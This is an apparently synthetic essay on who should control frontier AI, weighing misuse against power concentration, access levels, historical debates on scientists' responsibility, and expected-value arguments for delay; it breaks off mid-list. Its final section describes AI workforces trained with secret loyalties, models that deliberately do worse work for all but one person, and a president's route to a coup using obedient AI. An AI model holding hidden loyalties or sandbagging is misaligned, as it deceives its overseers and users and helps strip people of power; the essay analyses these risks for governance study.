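# Who should control advanced AI, and whether fear of misuse should stop research

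## The two dangers and the ways access can be given out

The debate over who should control advanced AI is mostly about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, answer medical questions and plan an experiment. That breadth makes frontier models useful to almost anyone, including people who want to do harm, and makes the best of them a source of power for whoever controls them.

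If many people hold a frontier model, some of them may use it to do great harm, but if only a few hold it, they may gain power that nobody can check. *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019) pointed to this conflict in the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. Under one of the declaration's principles, developers should restrict open access when misuse would endanger public health or safety, but under another, AI research should stay open to everyone.

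### Misuse and power concentration

Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system by people to cause serious harm. It does not include accidents or cases where an AI system acts against its users' wishes. For example, a person with little training in biology who wants to release a dangerous virus might ask a model why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 after tests could not rule out meaningful help to such novices. The harm is less hypothetical in computer crime, where criminals and state-linked groups already use AI tools in attacks.

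How much a model adds to such a danger depends on its uplift, which is how much it improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other means available. Researchers measure uplift by giving one group a model and another group only, say, an internet connection. In a hypothetical test where 10 of 100 novices finish a task with a search engine and 14 of 100 finish it with a model, the uplift is the difference, four percentage points.

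AI tools can give attackers uplift, but defenders use the same tools. The offence–defence balance describes whether a piece of knowledge or a tool helps attackers or defenders more. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing. Whether such findings help engineers repair the browser or help attackers break into it depends on who gets the tool first and how quickly people install the repairs.

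Power concentration means that a small group gains so much control over others that elections, courts, rivals or resistance can no longer check it. For example, a president could have engineers train the AI systems that make up most of the army to obey the president instead of the law. Those systems would fire on a parliament if ordered to, which human soldiers may refuse to do. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists this arrangement among several routes to a coup. An AI system could also be built with a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group, which outsiders would find harder to spot.

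Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, call power concentration extreme only if AI enables a person or small group to acquire power, they use it to disempower a majority, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it. An AI company does not meet this definition just by being rich and influential. AI differs most from older sources of power in its potential to entrench a ruler's power. Rulers have always needed generals, officials, soldiers and taxpayers, any of whom could withdraw their cooperation, but rulers who can automate those roles need them less. The result need not look like a catastrophe from the outside. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as a condition in which people may survive and even prosper, but lose influence over where their civilisation goes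 and any realistic way of getting it back.

The usual way to prevent misuse is to keep dangerous capabilities with a few trusted holders, but this doesn't stop those holders from misusing them. A company can train its model to refuse to help a stranger get a weapon and still run a copy without that training. Restricting access also widens the gap between insiders and everyone else. Jeremy Howard argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that anyone with the full version of a powerful model has far more power than someone who uses it through a restricted service. Spreading capabilities widely is the usual remedy for concentrated power, but it also gives them to would-be attackers.

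80,000 Hours concedes that catastrophic misuse would be much less likely if only one actor had dangerous capabilities. It does not think this settles the matter, partly because regulation and technical safeguards can reduce misuse even when several actors have those capabilities, and partly because competing to be the only one would push rivals to take reckless risks. Some measures also avoid the trade-off between preventing misuse and preventing concentrated power. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, makes bioterrorism harder no matter who controls the model.

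### Research, publication and use

Arguments about misuse often conflate three decisions: whether to do the research, whether to publish it, and who may use the result. Someone can favour caution about one and not the others.

*The Closing Window* (2026) describes a regime that would restrict large training runs and research into more capable general-purpose AI, but let people keep running existing systems on the grounds that these are not catastrophically dangerous. OpenAI did the opposite with GPT-6 Cyber, building the model and then limiting it to approved security customers. Decisions about publication can be made separately from those about research and use. Whittlestone and Ovadya divide them into what a laboratory releases, when, and to whom. For example, a team might describe a method but withhold the code, or withhold the details of a software flaw until the software's owners have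 fixed it.

They also suggest moving some of the scrutiny to the start of research, as hospitals do when an ethics board reviews a study before it recruits patients. They acknowledge that this is difficult because much AI research produces general capabilities. A review board cannot list everything people will do with a better reasoning system in the way it can ask what a drug trial will do to its subjects.

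The choice of decision matters because earlier restrictions are blunter. GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* calls this the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". A restriction close to the underlying capability blocks whole classes of use, including good ones, while one close to the harmful act can target just the offender. Stopping research is among the bluntest restrictions because it prevents both the attack and the defence against it. Banning one abusive customer barely affects anyone else, but the developer has to notice the abuse first.

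Pacing, or deliberately limiting how fast frontier AI advances without necessarily stopping it, is also a decision about research. Limits on access can also give people time, and how much that time helps depends on what they do with it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner wants defenders to treat the time before a capability spreads as a buffer. Operators of power and water systems, for example, could use it to rework their security.

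One argument for starting out cautious is that a laboratory can later publish what it withheld, but cannot take back what it has published. This is true of a single document or model, but less clearly true of a whole policy of restriction, because the people it empowers may not agree to end it. *Position Paper* (2024), on access to AI models, cites experts who think the risks of careless release and over-restriction could both become hard to reverse.

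### Five levels of access

Once a model exists, access to it can be set at many levels between secrecy and free distribution. The table lists five, from most closed to most open.

| Level of access | Who can see misuse | Who can withdraw access | Who depends on whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept inside the developer | The developer's own staff | The developer's leaders | Everyone outside depends on the leaders' restraint |
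| Shared with one government | Staff and the officials with clearance | The developer, until the government has its own copy | The government needs the company's engineers, the company needs the government's goodwill, and citizens depend on both |
| Restricted to selected users | The developer, from records of use | The developer, sometimes under government pressure | Selected users depend on the developer's vetting; everyone else depends on what those users choose to share |
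| Sold to the public as a monitored service | The developer, imperfectly | The developer, for one customer or a whole country | Customers depend on the developer's prices and rules |
| Released as open weights | Nobody, reliably | Nobody | Users need nobody's permission, but they need hardware, and they need the developer for the next model |

Keeping a model inside the company prevents most misuse by outsiders. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) lists the remaining risks as misuse by insiders, intrusion and theft. As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights, though they cite research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers. This level of access is the worst for power concentration, because courts, competitors and journalists can hardly check a capability they do not know exists.

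Bringing in a government gives the company an overseer, but whether that reduces the danger depends on who oversees the officials. 80,000 Hours warns that the same powers that make it harder for a company to seize power can make it easier for officials to do so. People in other countries may get no protection from the change.

Restricted access means letting only selected users have a model or capability, usually through a service the developer controls. For example, Anthropic currently offers the same underlying model as both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. The company sells Fable to the public with strong safeguards, while organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The level of access therefore depends on the capability and the user,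 so one model can be both publicly available and restricted.

Vetting works much better against amateurs than against states. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* sets exposure to misuse through an ordinary public service at 1. Restricted access scores 0.001 for the least skilled attackers and 0.090 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers, while open weights score 2 for all attackers. These values are assumed rather than measured, so the ninetyfold spread within restricted access is more informative than any single value. A government may also want to control the list of approved users. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to give more companies access to Mythos.

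With a monitored public service, the developer can watch for abuse, close accounts and roll out a fix to every user at once. But monitoring can miss abuse. Bengio and colleagues describe users who split a harmful task into harmless-looking questions and spread them over separate conversations. Tighter filters catch more of this but also obstruct honest users. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) relays Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than earlier ones did.

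Releasing a model with open weights means publishing its trained numerical parameters, so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it. Users can keep sensitive data on their own machines, adapt the model to a neglected language, and study it for flaws that the developer missed or did not disclose. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards. Websites that host models can delete a dangerous one, which deters casual users, but copies survive elsewhere. Licences do not help much either. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites the allegation that Meta's open-weight models were used in military applications even though the licence explicitly prohibited it. For models above a danger threshold, the paper proposes a middle option in which only credentialed researchers may download the weights, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank vet the scientists who use them.

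Some analysts would judge each open release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. This is a sensible way to avoid panic over a model no better than last year's. But Bengio and colleagues point out that a long series of releases, each adding an acceptable amount of risk, can create an unacceptable total.

### Why so few hold frontier AI, and what a head start is worth

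Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a few companies supply most of the equipment. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia accounted for 83% of the market for AI chips by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Leicht's *cut off* argues that supplying one more country or firm with frontier AI is also expensive, so a company short of capacity has less reason to seek new customers than an ordinary software seller does. Open weights reduce dependence on these suppliers but do not end it, because they provide a finished model without the means to make its successor.

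The leading AI companies in late 2026 are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all American. All three released new flagship models in November, none with open weights. Their ranking depends on the test. Fable 5.2 topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index that month, but in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of commercially valuable work. The best open-weight models are some months behind.

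A lead of months could matter far more in an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress once AI systems do most AI research. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and a rival is *L* months behind on the same path. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a six-month lag and a doubling time of twelve months, that factor is about 1.4. If automated research shortens the doubling time to one month, the same lag gives a factor of 64. Capability has no agreed unit, so these numbers indicate only the direction of the effect. The rival also still reaches each level six months after the leader. For the lead to last, the leader has to increase that gap in time or use it to stop others from following. The explosion may also never happen, or may end early enough for rivals to catch up, as 80,000 Hours allows.

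A policy that is tolerable when the leaders are closely matched might therefore be dangerous when one is far ahead, and a capability that is safe to sell today might become unsafe once it gives novices real help in causing harm. So the question is under what conditions fear of misuse justifies stopping research, limiting access, or neither.

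## Arguments for pursuing knowledge despite misuse, and for holding back

On 2 November 1945, three months after atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer spoke to the scientists who had built them. He had recently resigned as director of their laboratory at Los Alamos. Oppenheimer (1945), in *Farewell, Los Alamos*, defended the pursuit of knowledge even when it leads to something like the bomb. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

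1. It is good to find out how the world works.
2. It is good to give "mankind at large" the greatest possible power to control the world according to its own values.
3. Science does both, provided that scientists share what they learn with anyone who is interested.
4. Nobody can be a scientist without believing this and being willing to take the consequences.
5. Scientists therefore cannot stop such work, and they are right to resist treating science as a dangerous thing that someone must watch and manage.

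Premise 4 describes what scientists believe. It may explain why they built the bomb, but it does not justify building it, because a profession can require its members to believe something false. Their willingness to take the consequences adds little justification, since a weapon's consequences fall mostly on people who had no say in making it.

Premise 2 matters more for AI. It supports making discoveries that everyone can use, but not ones that a single company or government will keep to itself. A company that trains a powerful model and never releases it gives no power to mankind at large. The bomb did not fit the premise either, since one government paid for it, kept it secret and decided where to drop it.

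Oppenheimer saw this problem. In the same speech he objected to the American government's insistence on handling atomic weapons alone, noting that Americans were 140 million people out of two billion. He proposed a joint commission of nations to develop peaceful uses of atomic energy, near-compulsory exchanges of scientists between countries, and a ban on making bombs. Governments would treat these measures as an interim agreement and reconsider them after a year or two. He therefore defended free research while supporting a ban on one of its products.

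He also mentioned that some of his colleagues had felt atomic weapons were more likely to lead to a reasonable outcome if the United States developed them than if anyone else did. Many AI developers would recognize this motive. It is an argument for trusting a particular holder, and its strength depends on how that holder behaves.

### Four reasons to go ahead

Other defences of going ahead do not depend on who ends up with the knowledge. The simplest is that knowledge is good in itself. Most people would agree, but that would settle the question only if the value of knowledge overrode all others. Thomas Douglas (2014) points out in *The dual-use problem, scientific isolationism and the division of moral labour* that a society that accepted this would fund hospitals and schools only as far as they helped science. Heather Douglas (2003) gives another example in *The Moral Responsibilities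 of Scientists*. Controlled experiments on people might be the only way to understand fully how chemicals affect the body, yet no parent would hand over a child for them. The value of knowledge therefore has to be weighed against other values.

Oppenheimer's argument also supports some kinds of AI research more strongly than others. Working out why a neural network behaves as it does produces knowledge in his sense. Training a larger model by a familiar method also teaches researchers something, but it mostly produces a more capable product.

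Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who had taught Oppenheimer, made a different argument, that discoverers are not responsible for how others use their discoveries. The Harvard Crimson's *Prof. Bridgman Asks Agreement on Bomb* (1945) reports him saying that the government and people who had called for the weapon were responsible for it. Three years later he told *Time* magazine that if anybody should feel guilty, it was God, who "put the facts there".

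Jalloh (2024), in *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science*, argues that critics have oversimplified this view. On Jalloh's reading, Bridgman thought that only the values of inquiry, above all intellectual integrity, count within science, but that a scientist could voluntarily take on other duties. Bridgman did so himself when he measured how uranium and plutonium behave under extreme pressure. His measurements contributed to the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. At the Harvard meeting, he also called for international control of the bomb, with inspections and a promise from every country not to pursue such research without telling the others.

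This reading makes Bridgman more consistent, but it gives up most of what a defence against the charge of misuse would need. It protects the way scientists judge evidence, since a result does not become false because it is dangerous. It does not protect the decision to start a project, which a scientist also makes as a citizen.

Critics of Bridgman's position compare scientists with other people who supply useful but dangerous things. Thomas Douglas notes that a company selling household chemicals that can also be made into illegal drugs ought to think about who is buying them, even though it does not intend the harm. Scientific knowledge also has good and bad uses. Heather Douglas argues that scientists, like anyone else, are not excused from responsibility for negligence or recklessness. Someone who burns brush in a dry summer without thinking about how to control the fire is negligent,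 while someone who sees the danger and lights the fire anyway is reckless.

A more careful version of Bridgman's defence divides moral responsibility between scientists, who would pursue discoveries, and public bodies, which would judge their uses, much as a defence lawyer argues for the client and leaves justice to the court. Thomas Douglas considers this the most promising argument on Bridgman's side. The division avoids duplicated effort, and a specialist agency could assess whole classes of research at once.

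But the arrangement only works if the agency exists and does its job. When he wrote in 2014, most research ethics committees examined how scientists treated their human subjects and ignored what other people might do with the results. Even with a good agency, a quick check by the scientists themselves would add little work when the risk is clear and severe.

Heather Douglas adds that outsiders often cannot see the danger. Before the first atomic test, the physicists themselves asked whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and one of them, Hans Bethe, worked out that it could not. An agency able to catch every such problem would need to take part in every research decision. Scientists who handed it all responsibility for consequences would therefore lose the autonomy that Bridgman wanted to protect.

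The same defence has appeared in AI research. The Prindle Institute's *AI and Pure Science* describes how four researchers asked the publisher Wiley in 2019 to retract a paper on training algorithms to recognise ethnic groups by face. The groups included the Uyghurs, a Muslim minority whom the Chinese government has detained in large numbers. Wiley answered that the paper was about a technology, not its application. That answer is weak when a likely user of the technology is already running a surveillance programme against the people in the data.

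Bridgman's defence is stronger when nobody can tell where research will lead. In his lecture *Physics in the Contemporary World*, given two years after the Los Alamos speech, Oppenheimer (1948) admitted that physicists "have known sin". But he also held that no scientist can hope to evaluate what a study will eventually do for humanity, and that anyone can predict only that a sound study will produce knowledge.

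Thomas Douglas replies that some outcomes are much easier to predict than others. Misuse is more likely when there is a clear route from a finding to a weapon and some group is known to want that weapon. A government deciding whether to arm rebels in a civil war also faces great uncertainty, but few people would conclude that it may ignore what the rebels are likely to do.

Uncertainty about misuse is a better excuse for doing general AI research, whose uses nobody can list in advance, than for releasing a finished model without testing how much it would help someone cause harm.

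#### "Someone else will do it"

At the same Harvard meeting, Bridgman's colleague Wendell Furry said that research scientists worldwide already knew the basic principles of the bomb. If others will make a discovery anyway, refusing to make it seems to achieve nothing. Organising everyone to refuse also looks hopeless. *The Real Responsibilities of the Scientist*, a 1956 essay by the mathematician Jacob Bronowski, dismisses the idea of a great strike against war research because too many scientists are fallible.

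This argument is weaker than it sounds, because a refusal can delay a discovery even if it can't prevent it. Thomas Douglas gives the example of bird-flu researchers who agreed to suspend certain experiments for 60 days and ended up waiting about a year, which can be long enough to write rules or prepare defences. He suggests that small delays might also add up, since later discoveries build on earlier ones. He also argues that people may have a moral reason not to join a group that is doing wrong together, even if their own contribution makes no difference. This second reply will persuade only those who think complicity matters apart from its effects.

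The argument also reduces the benefits of going ahead, not just the harms. If a rival would make the same discovery a year later, the first discoverer can claim credit only for the lives saved by having it a year sooner, not for every life it ever saves. The choice is then between a year of extra benefit and a year of extra preparation.

How long one company's refusal delays a technology depends on how many others are close to developing it. Only a few companies can train frontier models, so one company's refusal matters more than it would in a field with thousands of capable laboratories. But if its rivals are months behind, the delay lasts only months. And if every company goes ahead because it expects the others to, that expectation can bring about the outcome each calls inevitable. The physicists who tried to keep fission research secret in 1939 had a similar problem getting everyone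 to agree.

#### Defence needs knowledge too

The remaining defence of pursuing knowledge is that stopping is itself dangerous. The physicist David Deutsch makes this case in *The Beginning of Infinity*. An essay from Human Progress quotes his example of a winter night in Oxfordshire, which could kill a person without clothing or other technology within hours. People survive there because of houses, farms, hospitals and an electrical grid, all of which somebody had to invent. The essay extends the point to asteroids and to dangers nobody has discovered yet, for which a society that stops learning will be unprepared.

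This is a strong argument against stopping forever, but a much weaker one against pausing. Suppose, to invent a number, that each year brings a 1 in 100,000 chance of a natural catastrophe that only new knowledge could prevent. A ten-year pause would then add a risk of about 1 in 10,000. If the pause also removed a 1 in 100 chance of an equally bad man-made catastrophe, it would be well worth it. Disease is a more serious objection to pausing, because people die every year of diseases that research would eventually make treatable.

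Deutsch's argument also largely leaves out the order in which discoveries arrive. A vaccine protects people only if it reaches them before the virus does, and a virus released by one person may require vaccinating billions.

### Refusal, relinquishment and information hazards

The case for restraint began with fear of the people in power. In *A Scientist Rebels* (1947), Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published his reply to a missile researcher at an aircraft company who had asked for a copy of a paper Wiener wrote during the war. He wrote that, after Hiroshima, supplying scientific information was no longer necessarily innocent. The scientists who built the bomb, he argued, had put "unlimited powers" in the hands of the people they were least inclined to trust, and spreading information about a weapon made its use practically certain. Wiener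 therefore refused to help and said he did not expect to publish future work that irresponsible militarists could use to do damage.

Wiener also opposed military secrecy, which he thought would make scientists irresponsible and eventually destroy science. He would not accept censorship unless he had a part in it. This position gives each scientist a personal veto over who receives their work, so it doesn't fit the usual choice between openness and state control.

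The veto had little effect in this case. Wiener admitted his correspondent could get the paper elsewhere with enough effort. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the socialist newspaper *Labor Action*, called the refusal honourable but of limited utility. People who withhold research can misjudge its uses as badly as those who pursue it. Wiener thought guided missiles could only kill foreign civilians and would never protect anyone at home, but armies later also used them to shoot down bombers and incoming missiles.

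Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, went much further in 2000 and called for limits on research into technologies he considered too dangerous. Making a nuclear weapon takes rare materials and large facilities, but Joy feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics might one day let people cause mass destruction with knowledge alone. The products of these technologies might also copy themselves, so a single release could spread without further help. And because companies were developing the technologies for profit, governments could not confine the work to secret laboratories. He considered defences as an alternative, but judged that they would come too late or be as dangerous as the threat.

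He proposed relinquishment, meaning giving up developing technologies that are too dangerous "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He was encouraged by the American decision to abandon biological weapons. He also wanted inspections, a code of conduct for scientists, and people willing to report violations. He conceded that inspecting commercial research would intrude on privacy and trade secrets.

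*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, a reply from the transhumanist movement, places Joy in a long line of theocrats and autocrats who attacked the pursuit of knowledge. The comparison is unfair to Joy's motives, but it identifies a gap in his proposal, since someone has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous and enforce that decision everywhere. His precedent is also narrower than his proposal, because the United States gave up biological weapons but not microbiology. Koepsell asks a narrower question, whether scientists have a duty to refuse work whose only or best uses are to cause harm. A general-purpose AI model would not meet that description, since most of its uses are harmless.

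In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. He distinguishes several types of hazard, including specific data such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, a general idea that tells people something is possible, and attention that points them towards a danger they had overlooked. Withholding only the data may not be enough, because a laboratory that announces a dangerous mutation without publishing the sequence still tells others that such a mutation exists.

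AI companies could also abuse the label "hazardous information." A company might have good reason to hide how someone got a model to design a toxin, but it might also use the label to hide an embarrassing safety failure, and the public would have trouble telling the difference.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In 2019 Bostrom asked whether there might be a discovery that no society like today's could survive. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that invents it, either invariably or by default. People cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

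The vulnerable world hypothesis, as reproduced in the forum post *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation has sufficiently left its "semi-anarchic default condition". *Civilizational vulnerabilities*, a summary of Bostrom's paper, defines devastation as a disaster at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade.

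Three features make up the semi-anarchic condition. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes. There is no reliable way to make all countries cooperate on a global problem. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

Bostrom illustrates the danger with a thought experiment he calls "easy nukes". A real nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are difficult to produce. Suppose physicists had instead discovered a way to set off a nuclear explosion with common materials. Among billions of people, some would have used it, and no police force could have watched everyone with access to the ingredients. The paper also describes vulnerabilities that involve no lone attackers, such as a new weapon that might give whichever country strikes first a decisive advantage, so that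 even leaders who wanted peace would be tempted to use it.

Whether a world is vulnerable therefore depends on its institutions and defences as well as its technology. Deutsch starts from the same point when he objects to the urn metaphor, telling an interviewer that "every white ball you take out and have reduces the number of black balls". A country that can make a new vaccine within weeks might survive a virus that would have ruined it a century earlier. But some useful discoveries also add dangers. Cheap DNA synthesis helps people make vaccines and could also help them make viruses. Whether progress removes more black balls than it adds is an empirical question. The metaphor doesn't answer it, and the fact that we have survived our inventions so far doesn't either, because people have tried only some of the possible technologies.

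Bostrom concludes that stabilising a vulnerable world would take greatly expanded preventive policing and global governance. To show how far the policing might go, he imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, with computers and officials checking the recordings. A government that could stop every would-be mass murderer this way could also stop every strike and opposition meeting. A global authority strong enough to enforce its rules on every country would have no outside rival to restrain it. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of despotism, but his argument doesn't remove it. A society might accept such a system to prevent a catastrophe that was never going to happen, and then be unable to dismantle the system.

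Defenders of free inquiry rely on science to correct itself, which helps with false claims but not with dangerous discoveries that are true. Physics corrects its errors quickly, and Oppenheimer remarked that the next issue of the journals takes care of them. But repeating the experiment behind a true discovery only confirms that it works. Oppenheimer also said that when scientists see something "technically sweet" they go ahead with it, and argue about what to do with it after they have succeeded. That order is reasonable only if people can still decide how to use the discovery once it has been made.

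### When waiting is better

Heather Douglas, who wants scientists to answer for foreseeable harm, thinks outright prohibition is very hard to justify, because nobody can be sure what the research will find and there are usually other ways to reduce the harm. One of these is delay, though the choice is often presented as one between going ahead and giving up a technology for good. An example with invented numbers shows when delay works.

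Suppose a biological discovery would save 10 million lives but also bring a 1% chance that someone will use it to start a pandemic that kills 500 million people. The expected loss from misuse is 1% of 500 million, or 5 million lives, so going ahead immediately would save an expected 5 million lives on balance. Under a permanent ban that worked perfectly, the discovery would neither save lives nor cause deaths.

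Now suppose researchers wait five years. One million people die because of the delay, but governments use the time to stockpile vaccines and improve disease surveillance, which cuts the chance of the pandemic to 0.1% and the expected loss from misuse to 500,000 lives. Waiting saves 10 million minus 1 million minus 0.5 million, or 8.5 million lives on average, more than either alternative.

In general, let *B* be the benefit, *c* the cost of waiting, *L* the size of the disaster, *p* its probability without a delay and *q* its probability after one. The three options are then worth:

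- going ahead: *B* − *pL*
- waiting: *B* − *c* − *qL*
- a permanent ban: 0

Waiting is better than going ahead when (*p* − *q*)*L* is greater than *c*, so that the expected harm the delay prevents is greater than the loss it causes. Waiting is better than a ban when *B* − *c* is greater than *qL*, so that the discovery is still worth having after the delay. The table shows how the best choice changes with the size of the pandemic and with what people do during the delay.

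| Deaths in the pandemic | Chance of pandemic after the delay | Go ahead now | Wait five years | Ban permanently |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million | 0.1% | 5 million | **8.5 million** | 0 |
| 500 million | 1% (no change) | **5 million** | 4 million | 0 |
| 2 billion | 0.1% | −10 million | **7 million** | 0 |
| 2 billion | 1% (no change) | −10 million | −11 million | **0** |

*Expected lives saved on balance, with the best option in bold.*

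Waiting is never the best choice in this table unless someone uses the time to reduce the risk, but a small reduction is enough. With the smaller pandemic, the delay is worthwhile once it brings the chance of disaster below 0.8%.

Waiting can also help without any new defences if people learn in the meantime whether the danger is real. Suppose researchers could find out for certain, with five years of study, whether the discovery would lead to a pandemic. They could then release it in the 99 cases out of 100 where it was safe and withhold it in the other. That would save about 8.9 million lives on average, whatever the size of the pandemic. Going ahead immediately gives up this chance to learn, so the possibility of irreversible loss is a reason to wait even when the odds look good.

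The calculation changes if a less careful group might make the same discovery during the five years. Suppose that group's version would bring a 3% chance of the smaller pandemic. If the group got there first, waiting would lead to an expected net loss of 5 million lives instead of a saving of 8.5 million. Waiting would be worse than going ahead if the chance of being overtaken were above about 26%. But this assumes that going first would stop the less careful group from causing the harm. Often it wouldn't, because that group could still make the discovery itself or copy it.

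It also matters whether people delay the research or only its publication. Delaying the research means nobody has the discovery in the meantime, while delaying only publication gives one group sole access to it for five years. Suppose it would be as bad as the smaller pandemic if that group used the discovery to seize power permanently. A chance of just 0.7% that this happens would cancel the advantage of waiting over going ahead.

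## How control of AI could become control of a country, in experts' scenarios and estimates

Someone who wants to take over a country needs more than sole access to a powerful technology. They also need soldiers to hold the capital, officials to run the ministries and workers to pay for both, any of whom can refuse. Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI that studies the concentration of power, argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that states have always had to bargain with the people whose labour they depend on, and that automation might end that bargain.

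### Why rulers need people who can refuse

Soldiers are the most obvious case. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A few battalions have sometimes been enough, as long as the rest of the army stayed out. But soldiers in mature democracies rarely attempt coups, because they are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too, and an officer who joins a plot without them is likely to go to prison.

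Civilians can also withhold cooperation. Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy* describes research on businesses, unions, faith groups and security forces in dictatorships and weakening democracies since the Cold War. The researchers put the chance of stopping a slide away from democracy at about 7.5% when opponents rely only on lawsuits, legislation and voting, and at around 53% with broad civil resistance. Broad movements may form more easily where a government is already weak, so resistance probably doesn't explain the whole gap. But if a ruler no longer needed these groups' cooperation, their resistance would be much less of a threat.

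Officials can hinder a ruler without rebelling. A *Los Angeles Times* opinion column, *Trump could learn a few lessons from President Xi* (2026), relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Chinese officials hide bad news from Xi Jinping and sometimes invent good news. In *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, Gunitsky (2026) explains that dictators often get poor advice because a capable general or minister is also best placed to lead a coup, so they tend to appoint loyal mediocrities and then govern badly.

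Gunitsky thinks AI could help a dictator by watching subordinates or by replacing them. China tried watching them with a system called Zero Trust, which compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. The officials pushed back, and in 2019 local governments began to dismantle the system.

Replacing people with AI would leave nobody to resist whoever controls it. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters do not exist, and that one advantage is they won't get arrested. The United Arab Emirates has announced that AI agents will take over half of its federal government operations within two years.

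### Loyal workforces, secret loyalties and exclusive access

Forethought's researchers are concerned with AI that would outperform the best human experts at designing weapons, planning and hacking, and could control robots able to replace soldiers. In April 2025 they considered such AI far beyond existing systems but plausible within five or ten years. They estimated that by 2030 one developer might run enough copies of an AI to equal 5 to 50 billion workers, if each copy needed about as much computation as a human brain. They argue that AI this capable would make coups more likely for three reasons.

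One risk is that an AI workforce could be openly loyal to a single leader. Commanders have to earn and keep a human soldier's loyalty, whereas developers can train a machine to obey a particular person and then copy it as often as they like. Forethought does not expect this to happen by default, since people would look closely at whether an army's robots obey the law. But even leaders with no thought of a coup would want obedient systems, because such systems get things done.

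It is also hard to specify what a machine should do instead. Suppose a president and a court disagree about whether an order is legal. Someone has to decide in advance which of them the machine will follow, and that person may be settling a constitutional crisis years before it happens.

An AI workforce could also have secret loyalties. In 2025, building one into a leading model would have taken a lot of technical work, and colleagues would probably have noticed. Once AI systems do that work, an executive could order it without any human witness. The first compromised generation could build the same loyalty into its successors, including those that design weapons. By the time an army tested its new robots, the tampering might be several generations old. Researchers have built and tested simple versions of such hidden dispositions. Auditors' chances of finding one in a much more capable model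 would depend on how good their own AI was and how much of the training data they could see.

Even if no army or ministry used AI, a few people could gain exclusive access to the best capabilities. Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink as costs rise, as automated research lets the leader pull ahead, and as governments merge projects for security. Access could also narrow within each company. Many employees can now use versions of a model with few safeguards, but a company worried about hacking or weapons will give fewer of them access. The chief executive could insist on an exception and ask that nobody monitor it. If AI systems have replaced most of the researchers by then, few people may be left to object, and a limit meant to prevent misuse will have helped to concentrate power.

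These dangers also reinforce each other. AI systems that work as engineers and openly take orders only from the chief executive are ideal for building secret loyalties into other models. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do worse work for everyone except one person, which would give that person exclusive access to its full abilities.

### A head of government's route

Several of Forethought's scenarios fit together into a route for an elected president, with people who could stop it at every step.

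1. The president persuades the armed forces to replace soldiers with autonomous robots and drones. Commanders are usually wary of giving weapons that much autonomy, so this probably takes a war, or a rival that is already doing it. The president doesn't need to automate the whole army, since small forces have carried out coups before.
2. The president has the machines trained to put presidential orders first. Procurement officials, military lawyers and the supplier's engineers could all object. But in many countries the head of state is formally the commander of the armed forces, so the demand sounds ordinary. It may be enough if nobody specifies what the machines should do when an order conflicts with the law.
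3. The president weakens the other institutions. Judges, legislators, journalists and voters can all resist at this stage, and civil servants can leak or stall. AI workers could replace the civil servants, including those who run elections, and search the law books for offences with which to charge opponents.
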